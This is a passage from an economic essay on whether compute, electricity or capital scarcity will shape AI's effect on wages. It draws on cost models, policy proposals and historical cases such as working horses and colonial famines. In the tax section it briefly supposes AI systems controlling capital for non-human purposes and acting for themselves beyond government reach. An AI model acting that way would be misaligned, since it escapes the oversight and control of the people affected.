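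High electricity prices also do little to discourage AI companies, because electricity is a small share of their costs. If the price rose by 5 cents per kWh, a home that uses 10,000 kWh a year would pay $500 more. The campus would pay $88 million more, which would raise its total costs by only 5%. In a shortage, households and ordinary factories would probably cut back long before data centres did.

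### Grid connections and electricity bills

Van Nieuwerburgh nevertheless thinks electricity infrastructure is the constraint on construction in many places, because grid capacity, transmission access and permits can take several years to secure. This is compatible with a 6% share, which reflects the price of electricity but not the cost of waiting for it. If a finished campus stood idle for a year, its owners would lose $1.64 billion of its value, which is more than 15 years of electricity bills. That gives developers a strong reason to build next to power plants, as Fortune reports they are doing.

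Households already have grid connections, so a queue for new connections restricts data centres more than it restricts people, although new homes and factories may have to wait too. Once a data centre is connected, it competes with everyone else for power.

That competition could grow quickly. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the United States has about 50 gigawatts of data centres and another 36 under construction, and developers' plans could add as much as 200 between 2026 and 2032. At full load, 200 gigawatts would use about 1,750 TWh a year, 11 times what AI-focused data centres used worldwide in 2025. Developers may never build much of this, since they can announce a project before securing power or customers.

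Data centres already seem to be raising electricity bills. A July 2026 article in Fortune's collection *Data centers* puts the added cost to the public at $23 billion, or about $70 per person in the United States. But AI-focused data centres used well under half of all data centres' electricity in 2025, so AI accounts for only part of this cost, though probably for a larger part of the recent growth.

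Prices also rise for reasons unrelated to data centres. In PJM, a power market that stretches from New Jersey to Illinois, the price that power stations receive for being available jumped from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. Expected demand from data centres was one cause, but power stations had also closed, and PJM had changed how it rates their reliability. Elsewhere, bills have gone up because of fuel prices, storm damage and the replacement of old power lines. Isolating AI's effect requires an estimate of what prices would have been with these other changes but without AI's demand.

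Households could even end up paying for data centres that never open. If a utility builds lines and substations for a campus that opens late or not at all, someone else has to cover the cost. Data Center Frontier's *The Gigawatt Buildout Faces the Execution Test* describes Oracle's challenge to rules that require it to put up collateral against this risk for a proposed one-gigawatt campus.

### Chip supply and the price of compute

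Demand for compute has kept ahead of supply. Quartz reports that only 1.4% of data-centre space was vacant, a record low, even though capacity had grown by 36%. SemiAnalysis has found that rents for AI chips are rising.

Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply that owning and powering one of the campus's chips costs about $2 an hour. As long as chips rent for well above that, companies have a reason to keep building.

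Companies have also begun to choose between using their compute and renting it out. According to Data Center Frontier, Meta has held early talks about renting up to $10 billion of computing capacity to Anthropic over about two years. If Meta can make such a deal, every task it runs on those chips has an opportunity cost equal to the rent Meta gives up. This is the mechanism in Smith's argument, but so far it determines which company uses the chips, not whether a person or an AI does a job.

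The chip shortage limits AI, but it also affects people who don't use AI. Data centres need so much memory that its price has soared, which has hurt makers of cars and personal computers. Still, people can manage without a new laptop more easily than without food or heating.

### Rock's law

Smith relies on Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore attributed it to Arthur Rock, a member of Intel's board (Conversable Economist, 2025).

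The claim fits the industry's first few decades fairly well. Hutcheson writes in *Design Costs too high?* that the cost of a factory approached $10 million in the 1970s, when people feared that such sums would ruin the industry. By 2015, a factory cost about $14 billion. If the first figure dates from 1975, the cost doubled every 3.8 years.

It is less clear that the law still holds. If costs had kept doubling every four years after 2015, a factory would have cost about $80 billion in 2025. Conversable Economist puts the cost of an advanced factory at more than $10 billion, so the actual cost is probably well below $80 billion.

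Even if the law held, computing power need not become more expensive, because newer factories produce far more of it. Under Moore's better-known law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. If a new factory costs twice as much as one built four years earlier and makes the same number of chips, it makes four times as many transistors for twice the money, so each transistor costs half as much. Chip History's *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) likewise concludes that transistors became cheaper while factories became more expensive.

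Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, is evidence that few companies will be able to make advanced chips. TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer, typically spends 30–50% of its revenue on factories and equipment. A handful of suppliers may charge high prices or expand cautiously, which could keep compute scarce for longer, but that depends on competition rather than a physical limit.

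### How the price of compute affects which work goes to AI

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, model how firms decide whether to give a task to AI. A person takes an hour to do the task and earns a wage of *w*. AI uses *q* units of compute at a price of *c* each, and a person then spends *r* hours reviewing and correcting the result. The firm chooses AI if

*cq* + *wr* ≤ *w*,

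which means that AI does every task for which

*q* ≤ (1 − *r*) × *w* / *c*.

Suppose the wage is $30 an hour, each review takes 12 minutes, and a chip costs $2 an hour. AI then does every task that it can complete in 12 chip-hours or less. The table shows how this threshold changes, with the effects of higher electricity and equipment prices calculated from the campus's costs.

| What changes | Price of a chip-hour | Most compute a task can need and still go to AI |
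|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.00 | 12 chip-hours |
| Electricity doubles in price | $2.12 | 11.3 |
| Equipment doubles in price | $3.28 | 7.3 |
| A shortage raises rents to $20 | $20.00 | 1.2 |

If the price of electricity doubled, very little work would shift back to people, but most of it would in a severe chip shortage. Lower wages have a similar effect to more expensive computing power. If the wage fell to $15 and a chip still cost $2 an hour, the threshold would drop from 12 chip-hours to 6. Hendrickson's argument that people would stay employed depends on wages falling in this way.

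In Esposito and Zhang's model, scarce compute also limits the gains from better AI. The price of compute rises as firms use more of it. They simulate a 50% improvement in AI's efficiency, along with cheaper ways to start new projects. Consumption is 8.0% higher after 15 years if the supply of compute responds strongly to its price, but only 5.7% higher if supply responds weakly.

### Krugman's argument about investment

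The trade economist Krugman (2026) argues in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* that data centres could lower wages even if AI replaces no workers, because they use capital that would otherwise employ people. He starts from Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus. Such a campus employs only 50 to 150 people once it is running. The average American worker works with about $700,000 of fixed assets, so the same money would support more than 10,000 jobs elsewhere.

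He expects companies to spend more than $10 trillion on data centres by 2032, and estimates that this capital will employ about ten million fewer people than it would have in other industries. Dividing $10 trillion by $700,000 gives about 14 million, which is higher than his estimate. He expects weaker demand for labour to hold down wages and shift income towards the owners of capital, but does not predict that ten million more people will be unemployed.

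All this assumes that data centres displace other investment instead of adding to it. *AI Versus Everything Else* (Krugman, 2026) shows that American investment in information technology has risen as a share of GDP since the start of 2023, while all other business investment has fallen. During the technology boom of the 1990s, both rose, mainly because foreigners invested heavily in the United States. Krugman sees no such inflow now. AI companies therefore compete with everyone else for the same savings, which pushes up interest rates. Higher rates discourage people from building houses and factories but have less effect on purchases of chips, which lose their value quickly whatever the interest rate.

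Economists at Goldman Sachs had reached a very different conclusion two months earlier. According to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026), they estimated that AI companies' borrowing had raised other firms' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points and reduced non-AI investment by perhaps $10 billion, compared with about $600 billion of AI investment this year. But they also found that data centres draw builders and equipment away from other projects, because data centres are more than twice as profitable to build.

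In Krugman's data, other investment fell while AI investment rose, but part of the fall could have another cause, such as the drop in demand for offices after the pandemic. However, AI companies are borrowing more. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) reports that large American technology firms sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025. Long-term interest rates had also risen sharply by the time Krugman wrote, so the August estimate may already be too low.

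His jobs figure probably overstates the loss, because he assumes all the displaced investment would have created jobs at the average rate. Much of the investment he thinks data centres displace is in housing, and a finished house employs almost nobody. Fewer new houses would still hurt people, but through higher rents.

The effect on wages would probably be noticeable but not catastrophic. About 160 million American workers each have $700,000 of fixed assets to work with, or $112 trillion in total. If data centres reduced that total by $10 trillion, each worker would have about 9% less. In a production function like Barnett's, with 40% of income going to capital, that would lower wages by about 4%, before counting anything that AI adds to output.

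### Ricardo on machinery

Krugman writes that he is following in Ricardo's footsteps. Ricardo had long believed that machinery benefits workers as well as everyone else, but he changed his mind in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of his *Principles*.

Ricardo imagines a capitalist who has £7,000 in buildings and tools and spends £13,000 a year on workers who produce food and other necessities. They produce £15,000 worth each year, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year, he has half the workers build a machine instead. At the end of the year, he has a machine worth £7,500 and £7,500 of necessities. After he takes his usual £2,000 profit, he has £5,500 left to pay workers.

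The capitalist still has £20,000 of capital, and the machine will go on earning him £2,000 a year, but he can now pay for less than half as much labour. Ricardo concluded that workers' fear of machinery was not based on "prejudice and error". In Krugman's version, the data centre takes the place of the machine, and the equipment that other workers would have used takes the place of the food.

Ricardo qualified his conclusion, and the same qualifications apply to Krugman's. He had assumed that the machine appeared suddenly, but in practice people introduce machinery gradually and pay for it mostly out of new savings. Cheaper goods would also let capitalists save more, and these savings would eventually employ as many people as before. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home. That argument assumed that machines would always need people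 to make and operate them, which would no longer be true with AGI.

In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), the economist Nassau Senior distinguished two ways machinery can reduce wages. People may spend their time building machines instead of producing what workers consume, which resembles Krugman's concern. Or the machines may use up more of what workers consume than they produce, which resembles Barnett's concern about energy.

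### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, models three possible paths for the American economy. It assumes that by 2030 AI does 4%, 12% or 30% of the tasks people did in 2024, and it attaches no probabilities to these scenarios.

| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
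|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in office, sales, professional and management jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third, so workers' total pay is almost exactly what it would be without AI. Nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. Total pay in office and professional work falls by 31%, while electricians and others whose work AI doesn't affect earn much more. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers worth about 9% of GDP could make up the losses of office and professional workers and still leave everyone else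 better off.

Fortune (2026) points out that the model leaves out consumer demand. If many people lost their incomes, they would spend less, which could put others out of work too. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this omission.

The results also depend heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 30% higher than without AI if investors supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return, but 9% lower if the supply of capital responds weakly.

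This seems to contradict Smith, who expects scarcity to protect wages, but Korinek and colleagues make different assumptions. They do not distinguish compute from other capital, so when AI needs more capital, workers' tools and buildings become more expensive too. They also fix in advance how much work AI takes over, so higher costs do not return tasks to people as they do in Esposito and Zhang's model. Scarce compute can help workers by making AI expensive, but a general shortage of capital can hurt them, as Krugman fears.

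### Why a few years of data cannot settle the long run

Employment figures do not yet show which scenario is under way. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios barely differ until after 2027. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden improvement in AI's efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6%, but if the same improvement is spread over seven years, hours never fall by more than about 0.2%. American data up to early 2026 rule out the sudden case. They fit the gradual one, but they would look the same if AI had no effect on employment.

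Narrower studies give mixed results. Esposito and Zhang cite research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. A Danish study found no effect on earnings or hours two years after workplaces adopted AI, and ruled out effects larger than 2%.

Even several years of rising wages would not show that people's livelihoods are safe. Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics, which is partly why pay for manual work rises so much in their extreme scenario. In Restrepo's model, wages can peak just before AI learns to do the last tasks that only people could do.

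Prices are more useful for showing whether chips or electricity is the tighter limit now than for predicting which will be later. A few years of high chip rents could mean either that compute will stay scarce or that chip factories are still catching up with demand. Electricity's share of the cost of compute would be a better sign of lasting change. If that share rose from about 6% towards 20% because chips had become cheap, the economy would be moving from the conditions Smith describes towards those Barnett fears, even if electricity bills had not yet risen.

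## Horses, colonised peoples and famines as historical evidence

Critics of the comparative-advantage argument often point to horses, Native Americans and the victims of famine in colonial India. All could produce something people wanted, yet many lost their livelihoods, their land or their lives. The relevance of these cases to AI depends on what each group could offer, which resource was in dispute and who controlled it.

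### Why engines replaced horses

For most of the nineteenth century, new technology created more work for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how the railway between Liverpool and Manchester cut the number of daily coaches on the route from 29 in 1830 to one in 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

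The internal combustion engine had a different effect because it could eventually do nearly everything a working horse did. The table draws on Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007) and Csorba's 1959 report for the US Department of Agriculture, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*. The English figures come from the agricultural census, as given in Vision of Britain's *Generalised Categories for Horses*. The French figures come from *Green Assets of Equines in the European Context of the Ecological Transition*.

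| Population | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and mules, US farms | 26.7 million (1918) | 3.1 million (1960) | −88% |
| Of these, northern Plains and nearby states | 7.8 million (1920) | 0.5 million (1958) | −93% |
| Of these, South Atlantic and East South Central states | 4.4 million (1920) | 1.3 million (1958) | −70% |
| Horses in US towns and mines | 3.45 million (1910) | 0.38 million (1925) | −89% |
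| Horses, English farms | 1.16 million (1901) | 0.82 million (1931) | −30% |
| Horses, mules and donkeys, France | 3 million (about 1900) | Under 0.5 million (about 2000) | More than −80% |

Horses and mules stayed in use longest in the American South, where labour was cheap and many farms were too small to justify a tractor. They are still common in poorer countries, although the totals are uncertain. *Equid population dynamics in Mexico over five decades* finds that the United Nations' 2022 figure for Mexico was eight times the country's farm census count, which leaves out animals kept off farms.

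Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that horses were displaced because city land for stables and people's time to look after horses were scarce, not because of food, which became cheaper. American figures partly support him. Between 1920 and 1925, the number of horses off farms fell by 82%, while the number of horses and mules on farms fell by only about 12%. But cars and lorries were also ready for city streets before tractors could do most farm work. Early tractors could plough a field but could not weed between rows of growing crops.

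Farm horses, too, took a lot of land and labour to keep. Each needed about three acres of crops a year, and in 1915 American horses and mules ate the produce of 93 million acres. Caring for farm horses and mules took 792 million hours in 1944, about 63 hours per animal. By 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still worked their horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses an example to show why comparative advantage did not cover these costs. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. Ploughing an acre means giving up 5 ton-miles of haulage for the horse and 10 for the tractor, so the horse should plough, which frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles.

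Suppose haulage pays 20 cents a ton-mile, and a horse adds $2 a day to a farm's income. If tractors become common and the price falls to 5 cents, the horse adds only 50 cents a day. Its comparative advantage has not changed, but a farmer who spends $1 a day on its feed and care is better off without it. Cheaper feed would help. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but that was not enough to save most working horses.

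Slaughter explains only part of the decline in horses and mules on American farms. In 1940, their number fell by 314,000, and inspected slaughterhouses killed about 19,000. Most of the fall came from farmers breeding too few foals to replace the animals that died. Slaughter's share grew later, reaching almost half of the annual decline in 1956. Horse numbers have since recovered to about 9 million, according to Kilby, mainly because people enjoy riding and keeping them.

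### Whether workers resemble horses

The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief made the comparison between workers and horses famous. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that people would become less important in production, as horses had in farming. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes another of his 1983 articles, which pointed out that a farmer could not put off buying a tractor by feeding the horses fewer oats. A horse's ration is like a subsistence wage because the animal cannot work if its ration falls below a certain level.

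Leontief also warned against taking comfort from rising productivity. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he noted that the harvest per horse rose as tractors took over, simply because there were fewer horses. Output per worker could likewise rise while employers needed fewer workers.

But he did not think people would share the horses' fate, because they can reason and vote. He wanted governments to shorten the working week and support family incomes. The essay *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that horses never chose to trade with their owners and could not refuse. Horses also could not retrain or save their earnings. These differences matter, but a horse that was free to leave the farm would still have needed three acres of someone's crops. Horses could have lived on the rent if they had owned the 93 million acres that fed them.

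In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) gives an economic reason why people should do better than horses did. He argues that engines were about 100 times as good as horses at everything, so there was little to gain from dividing the work between them. AI is much further ahead of people at some tasks than at others, which leaves more room for specialisation.

The farm records do not support his account of horses. In 1940, four-fifths of American farms with tractors also had horses or mules, which would make little sense if tractors had been equally superior at every job. In 1956, farmers still used horse-drawn machines to plant about 12% of the land sown by corn and cotton planters, but only 2% of the land sown by grain drills. The number of horses collapsed even though they kept a comparative advantage in some work for decades.

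Tabarrok's other arguments are stronger. He argues that people, unlike horses, can use new technology such as tractors, but AGI could use it too. He also argues that people own the machines and may spend the proceeds on things that other people make, but this depends on who owns the AI and what they want to buy. One reader of *What About the Horses?* objected that raising a new worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting another copy of an AI takes perhaps 20 minutes. Engines had a similar advantage, since factories could make them faster than farmers could breed horses.

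### Trade and land in North America

Native Americans governed themselves and controlled their land when they began trading with Europeans, so being property cannot explain their losses. They also had a clear comparative advantage in skins and furs. Creek, Cherokee and other hunters in the Southeast supplied deerskins, and by the early 1700s Charleston was exporting about 50,000 a year. Hunters further north supplied beaver pelts. In return, they received cloth, guns and metal tools that they would have found hard to make themselves.

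In some places, this trade probably delayed the loss of land. The Hudson's Bay Company bought furs in northern Canada for two centuries from 1670 and needed Native trappers to supply them. Few settlers wanted to farm there. Further south, Britain and France competed for trade and military alliances with Native nations, which gave those nations more bargaining power until France lost most of its North American territory in 1763.

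Where settlers wanted Native land, trade could speed up its loss. Native hunters bought goods on credit, and their debts mounted as deer became scarce. In 1773, Creek and Cherokee leaders gave up more than two million acres in Georgia to clear their debts to traders. President Thomas Jefferson later treated debt as a way to obtain land, writing in an 1803 letter that when Native leaders could not pay their debts, "they become willing to lop them off by a cession of lands".

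Two years later, the Choctaw ceded about four million acres for roughly $50,000 and a small annual payment. Nearly all of the $50,000 went to a trading company they owed money to. The Choctaw received little more than a cent an acre, while the federal government was selling public land for at least $2 an acre.

Becoming more productive did not enable the Cherokee to keep their land. By the 1830s, many ran farms and some owned cotton plantations worked by enslaved people. Georgia's settlers wanted the land more than anything the Cherokee could sell them. The US Army forced most of the remaining Cherokee west in 1838, and by a common estimate about 4,000 of roughly 16,000 died.

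The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney explain this change in *Raid or Trade?* (1994). When both sides were similarly strong, each usually stood to lose more by fighting than by negotiating. Settlers had less reason to bargain as their numbers grew and a standing army took over the fighting. This is consistent with Ricardo's principle, as *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out. Europeans could gain from trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, but they could gain still more by taking it.

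Disease makes it harder to isolate the effect of trade. Epidemics killed much of the Native population and weakened the survivors' ability to resist. Trade also sometimes spread infection. In 1837, a fur company's steamboat carried smallpox up the Missouri River, and the outbreak killed most of the Mandan people.

### Famine as a loss of purchasing power

People can also lose access to what they need without anyone taking their property. Smith thinks that growing cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. Farmers who switched from grain to cotton had to buy more of their food, so rising grain prices hurt them more.

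The largest famine of the period began in 1876, when the rains failed across much of southern and western India. Estimates of deaths range from about 5 million to 10 million. India exported more than 300,000 tonnes of wheat in the financial year 1877–78, so some food went to richer buyers abroad while people in India starved. At 200 kg per person, that wheat would have fed about 1.6 million people for a year. But stopping exports would not have been enough to end the famine, because it affected more than 50 million people and much of the wheat came from other regions.

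Poor people's incomes had collapsed too. Drought left farm labourers without work just as grain prices more than doubled. On some public relief works, officials paid a man a pound of grain and a small coin a day for hard labour. The grain supplied about 1,600 calories, well below what such work requires.

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people starve when they cannot obtain enough food with what they own, grow or earn, which can happen even if there is enough food nearby. Suppose a barber gives ten haircuts a day and each earns him enough to buy half a kilogram of rice, for a total of 5 kg. If the price of rice triples and he loses half his customers, he can buy only about 0.8 kg a day. His family cannot live on that, even though he may still be the best person in the village to cut hair.

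Sen's best-known example is the Bengal famine of 1943, which he estimated killed about three million people. He calculated that Bengal had 13% more food that year than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had raised incomes in Calcutta and pushed up the price of rice, while rural wages lagged far behind. This "boom famine", as Sen called it, is the closest of these cases to Smith's warning that the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or food. Critics argue that the harvest statistics were unreliable and that Bengal had less food than Sen believed. If so, the boom was a less important cause, although rural workers still could not afford enough rice.

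Trade sometimes helped prevent famine. Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson found in 2010 that poor rains were much less likely to cause famine in Indian districts after the railway arrived, because merchants could bring in food from elsewhere. Government policy also made a large difference. When crops failed in Bihar in 1873–74, officials imported more than 400,000 tonnes of rice from Burma, and very few people starved. Their superiors criticised them for spending too much, and the response to the next famine was far less generous. The victims could not vote the officials out. Sen observed that no independent democracy with a free press had suffered a major famine, which supports Leontief's point about the vote.

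The Colorado River, Smith's other example, is a much milder case, because nearby households can usually buy the water they need. Smith attributes the farms' large share to market forces, though much of it results from laws that favour whoever claimed the water first. Cities can often pay more for water than farmers can, and some now buy it from them. Competition for a shared resource therefore need not hurt households, especially if they need little of it and can outbid other users.

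### The long record of automation and rising wages

Most people, by contrast, became richer over two centuries in which machines took over one kind of work after another. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that British real wages rose by 123% between 1840 and 1900. Smith reports that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after adjusting for inflation. Working hours also fell for a long time. According to Leontief, the average week in American manufacturing shrank from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s.

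The tractor is an especially useful comparison because it replaced both horses and people. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 it was saving American farms the work of at least 1.7 million people a year. Agriculture employed 25–30% of American workers in the early 1930s and only 2–3% in 1982, yet the country did not develop permanent mass unemployment. Farm workers and their children moved into factory, shop and office jobs that horses could not do.

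Leontief's 1982 warning was too pessimistic about the years that followed. American unemployment was above 10% when he published it, but later fell below 5.5% several times. Conversable Economist argues that technology instead contributed to greater inequality and made life harder for less skilled workers.

Even where mechanisation eventually benefited workers, the gains could take decades to arrive. By Allen's estimate, British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12%. Handloom weavers' earnings fell by more than half as power looms spread, and most weavers never regained what they had lost. Ricardo had this kind of harm in mind when he changed his view of machinery.

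The American figures also depend on what they measure. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* notes that median real wages have barely risen since 1979, which seems to contradict Smith. That figure tracks weekly pay for full-time workers, while Smith's appears to cover individuals' yearly income, which also rises when more women take paid jobs or people work more hours.

### Why these cases cannot give a probability

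The harmful cases disprove the claim that comparative advantage always protects the weaker party, but critics chose them for their bad outcomes, so they do not show how often that protection fails. A fair count would also include cases like Japan, which opened its ports under threat from the US Navy in the 1850s. Japan kept its land and government, and the economists Daniel Bernhofen and John Brown estimate that trade raised its national income by up to 8 or 9%.

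Even a complete count would be a poor guide to the effects of AGI. AI might be more dangerous to workers than European settlers or the merchants who outbid Indian labourers, because it can be copied in minutes and might not depend on human work. But many of the people whose jobs AI threatens may be better protected because they can vote and already own property, whereas most of the historical victims had little or no say in government.

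The record of rising wages is similarly limited as evidence. Machines have always left some essential work that only people could do, but AGI, by definition, would leave none. Someone in 1900 could have pointed to a century of inventions that had left horses with more work than ever, but within twenty years the number of horses in American towns had begun to collapse.

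## Income from ownership, public transfers and limits on data centres

Unlike horses, people can own assets, so they could live well on very low wages if they had enough other income. There should be plenty of it if Restrepo is right that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would rise, even before counting income from compute. But his result does not determine who would receive that income.

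### Two people and two acres

Suppose Ann and Ben each farm an acre, and Ann owns both. As in the earlier example, AI raises the rent on an acre from $10 to about $5,000 a day and cuts the daily wage from $90 to $45.

| Daily income | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ann (wage and rent) | $110 | $10,045 |
| Ben (wage only) | $90 | $45 |
| Both | $200 | $10,090 |

Ann and Ben's total income rises fiftyfold, while Ben's falls by half to $45 a day. If he needs $60 a day to live, he cannot survive on his earnings. A 1% tax on land rent would collect $100 a day. Splitting it equally would raise Ben's income to $95, more than he had before AI, and leave Ann with $9,995. The tax would not reduce production, because Ann cannot respond by supplying less land. Ben would not need the tax if he had owned one of the acres.

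### Who owns land, shares and pensions now

The Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of American families found that 66% owned their home and 58% owned shares, directly or through funds and retirement accounts. The typical family with shares held about $52,000 in shares. Drawing 4% of that a year would provide less than $6 a day. If AI made shares ten times as valuable, the same family could draw $57 a day, but the 42% of families without shares would gain nothing from this. The richest tenth of households own roughly nine-tenths of all shares held by households, and the poorest half own about 1%.

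Owning a home protects a family from rising rents, but the family has to sell it or rent out part of it to get an income. Small farmers also have some protection because they can grow their own food. Sarah Lowder and colleagues estimated in 2021 that 84% of the world's farms are smaller than two hectares. These farms cover only about 12% of farmland, while the largest 1% cover more than 70%.

The International Labour Organization estimates that about 80% of people above retirement age receive a pension. But many public pensions depend on taxes on current workers' wages, so governments would need another way to pay for them if wages collapsed.

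### Taxes and cash payments

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) examine how governments could replace taxes on wages. If workers receive 60% of national income, a 30% tax on wages raises 18% of national income. If their share fell to 5%, even a 100% tax could raise no more than 5%.

They would rely first on taxing consumption. A 25% sales tax takes a fifth of whatever people spend, whether the money comes from wages, rent or shares. Someone who spends $45 a day pays $9, and someone who spends $10,000 pays $2,000. If the government divides the revenue equally, the tax redistributes income even though everyone pays the same rate.

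The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, considers such reforms unnecessary. The foundation's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) argues that the labour share is unlikely to fall far, because displaced workers will find other jobs. But new jobs alone would not keep the share up. In Restrepo's model, the labour share approaches zero even though everyone keeps working.

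A tax on AI can raise money without protecting wages. Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI tokens only when consumers buy them and exempt businesses, so that the tax does not discourage investment. Such a tax would not change an employer's choice between a worker and AI. A tax on the compute that businesses use would make AI more expensive for them. In Esposito and Zhang's example, raising the price of a chip-hour from $2 to $3 would shift every task that takes AI between 8 and 12 chip-hours back to people. Korinek and Lockwood accept that taxes can steer companies towards technology that helps workers, but think this stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

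They reserve compute taxes mainly for a later stage, when AI systems control much of the economy's capital and use it for purposes other than human consumption. They compare taxing this capital to harvesting a growing stock, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which is often put at about 4%. On $100 trillion of AI capital, that would pay $500 a year to each of eight billion people. It is doubtful that governments could collect the tax if AI systems act for themselves.

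Cash payments would also have to keep up with the price of necessities. In the earlier energy example, when energy costs $1 per kWh, a person needs $48 a day for energy alone but can earn at most $32, so a payment of $16 would fill the gap. At $2 per kWh, the payment would have to be $52. A right to 48 kWh a day would protect people at either price, and they could sell whatever they did not use.

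### Shared ownership of AI

Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns. Korinek and Lockwood discuss sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of a whole country, and Universal Basic Capital, which would give each person a stake in AI companies. Both work as insurance because the shares should pay much more if AI replaces most workers. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares pay little, but people still have their wages.

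How much protection public funds and investment accounts give depends on their size. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian, so spending 3% of it a year provides over $9,000 each, or about $25 a day. A 2025 United States law gives children born from 2025 to 2028 an investment account with $1,000 from the government. If the account grew by 7% a year, it would hold about $3,400 when the child turned 18. Spending 4% of that a year would provide around 37 cents a day.

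Companies could also promise to share exceptionally large profits, an arrangement called a windfall clause. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement that capped investors' returns and assigned any profits above the cap to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit received a stake of about 26% instead. A company's promise is therefore weak protection unless others can enforce it.

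### How a cap on data centres would work

Smith would protect people's access to energy and land more directly. In his 2026 introduction to *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he calls for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of either, though perhaps not through a hard cap. He mentions taxing AI's owners as an alternative in the original essay.

A cap on data centres' energy use could leave people enough energy at a price they can pay. In the energy example, a day's work is worth $44, and AI can do it with 12 kWh and $20 of other costs, so its owners can pay up to $2 per kWh. Suppose the economy produces 1,080 kWh a day and has ten people, who each need 48 kWh a day. AI's owners could outbid them for all the energy. If a law limits data centres to 600 kWh a day, 480 kWh are left for people. If energy costs $0.10 per kWh to produce and people no longer have to bid against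 data centres, each person can buy enough for $4.80 a day.

AI's owners would then pay up to $1.90 per kWh for permission to use energy within the cap, on top of the $0.10 for the energy itself. A day's work by AI would therefore still cost $44, and a person could still earn that much. Energy is as scarce as before, but the cap has turned a shared limit into an AI-specific one, because only AI's owners pay the added cost.

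| Per day | AI's owners buy all the energy | Data centres limited to 600 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Days of work done by AI | 90 | 50 |
| Days of work done by people | 0 | 10 |
| Value of all work | $3,960 | $2,640 |
| Value after AI's other costs | $2,160 | $1,640 |

The cap reduces output by $520 a day, or $52 per person. Each person would need the same $52 in cash if energy cost $2 per kWh. With that money, people would buy the same 480 kWh and leave AI the same 600. A well-chosen cap therefore reduces output no more than a transfer that keeps people equally well supplied. A cap that is too tight reduces output further: if it left people a spare 12 kWh that they used to heat a swimming pool, AI would do $24 less work.

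Who gets the permits also matters. If the government sold them for $1.90 per kWh, it would raise $1,140 a day, or $114 per person. If it gave them to existing data centres, the centres' owners would keep that money.

A cap on data centres' energy use would protect people's energy supply better than their wages. If AI became ten times as efficient, 600 kWh would power 500 days of work instead of 50. Competition from the extra work could push wages far below $44, though people would still have their 480 kWh. A cap could also discourage companies from building power plants. Governments could reduce this problem by letting data centres use any additional energy they paid to produce, as long as the new plants did not take land or equipment that people needed.

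### Limits that governments have adopted or proposed

Most American rules so far pause construction instead of reserving energy for people. In July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a one-year pause on state environmental permits for new data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reports that developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid. At full load, these would use about 105 TWh a year, roughly 70% of the electricity New York uses now.

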